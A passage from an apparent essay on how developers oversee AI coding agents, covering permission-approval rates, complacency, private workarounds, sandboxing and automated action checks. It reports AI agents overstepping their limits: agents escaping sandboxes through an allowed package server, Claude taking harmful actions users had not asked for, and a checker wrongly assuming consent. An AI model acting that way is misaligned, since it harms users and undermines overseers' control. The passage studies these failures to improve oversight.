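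Willison has written publicly about reviewing less of his coding agents' work. The blog post *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled* quotes his earlier rule never to commit code that he couldn't explain to somebody else. In October 2025 he suspected that knowing when to skip close review was becoming a key skill, and wrote, "This feels deeply uncomfortable!" By May 2026 he no longer reviewed every line, even in production software. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, he called the change in his work "disturbing". Later that year he argued that reading every line had never been the most effective way to check a change. The agents had improved, so he may have learned that they needed less checking, but someone who was merely getting used to the risk could have written the same posts.

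If developers were replacing one safeguard with another, those who gave agents more freedom should have used more of the other safeguards. Wu and colleagues looked for this and found no sign of it. Only 20% of their respondents logged or audited what agents did. Watching an agent also works better against slow mistakes than fast ones. A developer can redirect an agent that spends ten minutes on the wrong approach, but a command that sends out a password may finish before she can react. The evidence therefore suggests that developers have become complacent about requests to run individual commands, though it is still unclear whether watching the agent makes up for this.

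### Counting missed errors

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, but that figure doesn't measure how careful they are. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A developer who refuses 9 dangerous requests and 21 harmless ones has the same 97% approval rate as a developer who refuses 1 dangerous request and 29 harmless ones.

Researchers would have to measure what developers miss to decide between the two explanations. They could place harmless imitations of dangerous commands in developers' ordinary work, with their consent, and count how many each developer stopped in time. If experienced developers who watch the agent caught as many as those who carefully read each request, supervision would have become more efficient. If the catch rate fell as developers gained experience, complacency would be the better explanation.

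The closest available data come from sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated checks. However, users chose their own settings, an AI model graded the harm, and the sample included only flagged sessions. The comparison also does not cover people who turn off all checks and watch.

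### Workarounds that managers don't see

Allspaw (2026), in *Common reverberations of introducing AI*, adapts a pattern described by the safety researchers David Woods and Sidney Dekker to explain why a company may not notice that its review is weakening. A new tool raises expectations but brings complications, such as code that looks right but handles errors badly. Developers cope by inventing private rules, such as never letting the agent change the login system. These workarounds keep the work going, so managers see higher output and few problems.

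As the volume of code grows, developers may start to skim it, using their own rules for what to check. Eventually a fault arises that those rules don't cover. Managers who never knew about the extra review work then conclude that the developer should have caught the fault.

Allspaw invented these scenarios to be plausible and doesn't present them as data. But the company that He and colleagues studied fits part of his account, because its measure of success counted the extra pull requests but not the less thorough review, which resembles structural secrecy. Unlike the Bedford pilots, who dropped a safeguard, developers with private rules add one that their company doesn't know it depends on. The company may lose that safeguard if an experienced developer leaves.

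### Limits that don't depend on attention

The most direct remedy is to restrict what an agent can reach. An agent without access to the production database can't delete it, even if nobody checks the agent's commands. Willison wants agents to work without data or tools that could cause harm. Anthropic considers isolation safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability, and says that network access weakens the barrier. OpenAI's agents, for example, escaped their sandboxes through a package server they were allowed to use.

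Backups and version control let developers undo many mistakes, such as deleting files, but developers cannot take back a password or customer record once an agent has sent it to a stranger.

Another option is to have software check each action. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Anthropic made this the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026, changing the rule openly and publishing its evidence. In the tester experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it let through, so also requiring their approval would have raised the share blocked to just under 90%.

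In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, the check did somewhat worse, missing 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. Sometimes this was because the user had approved a similar action before, so an automated reviewer can evidently also apply a precedent too broadly. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

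In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants set a standing rule for each type of consequence before supervising a simulated day of an agent's work. Salerno and colleagues report that these rules blocked less overreach than either individual approvals or automated review. Participants mostly chose "ask me", so they still received the requests that the rules could have replaced.

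For code review, Bodkin and colleagues propose occasional audits in which developers explain selected work, without help from AI, to independent auditors. If the developers cannot explain it, development of that work stops until they can. Nobody has tested whether such audits reduce errors, but they would measure understanding directly, unlike counts of approvals or comments.
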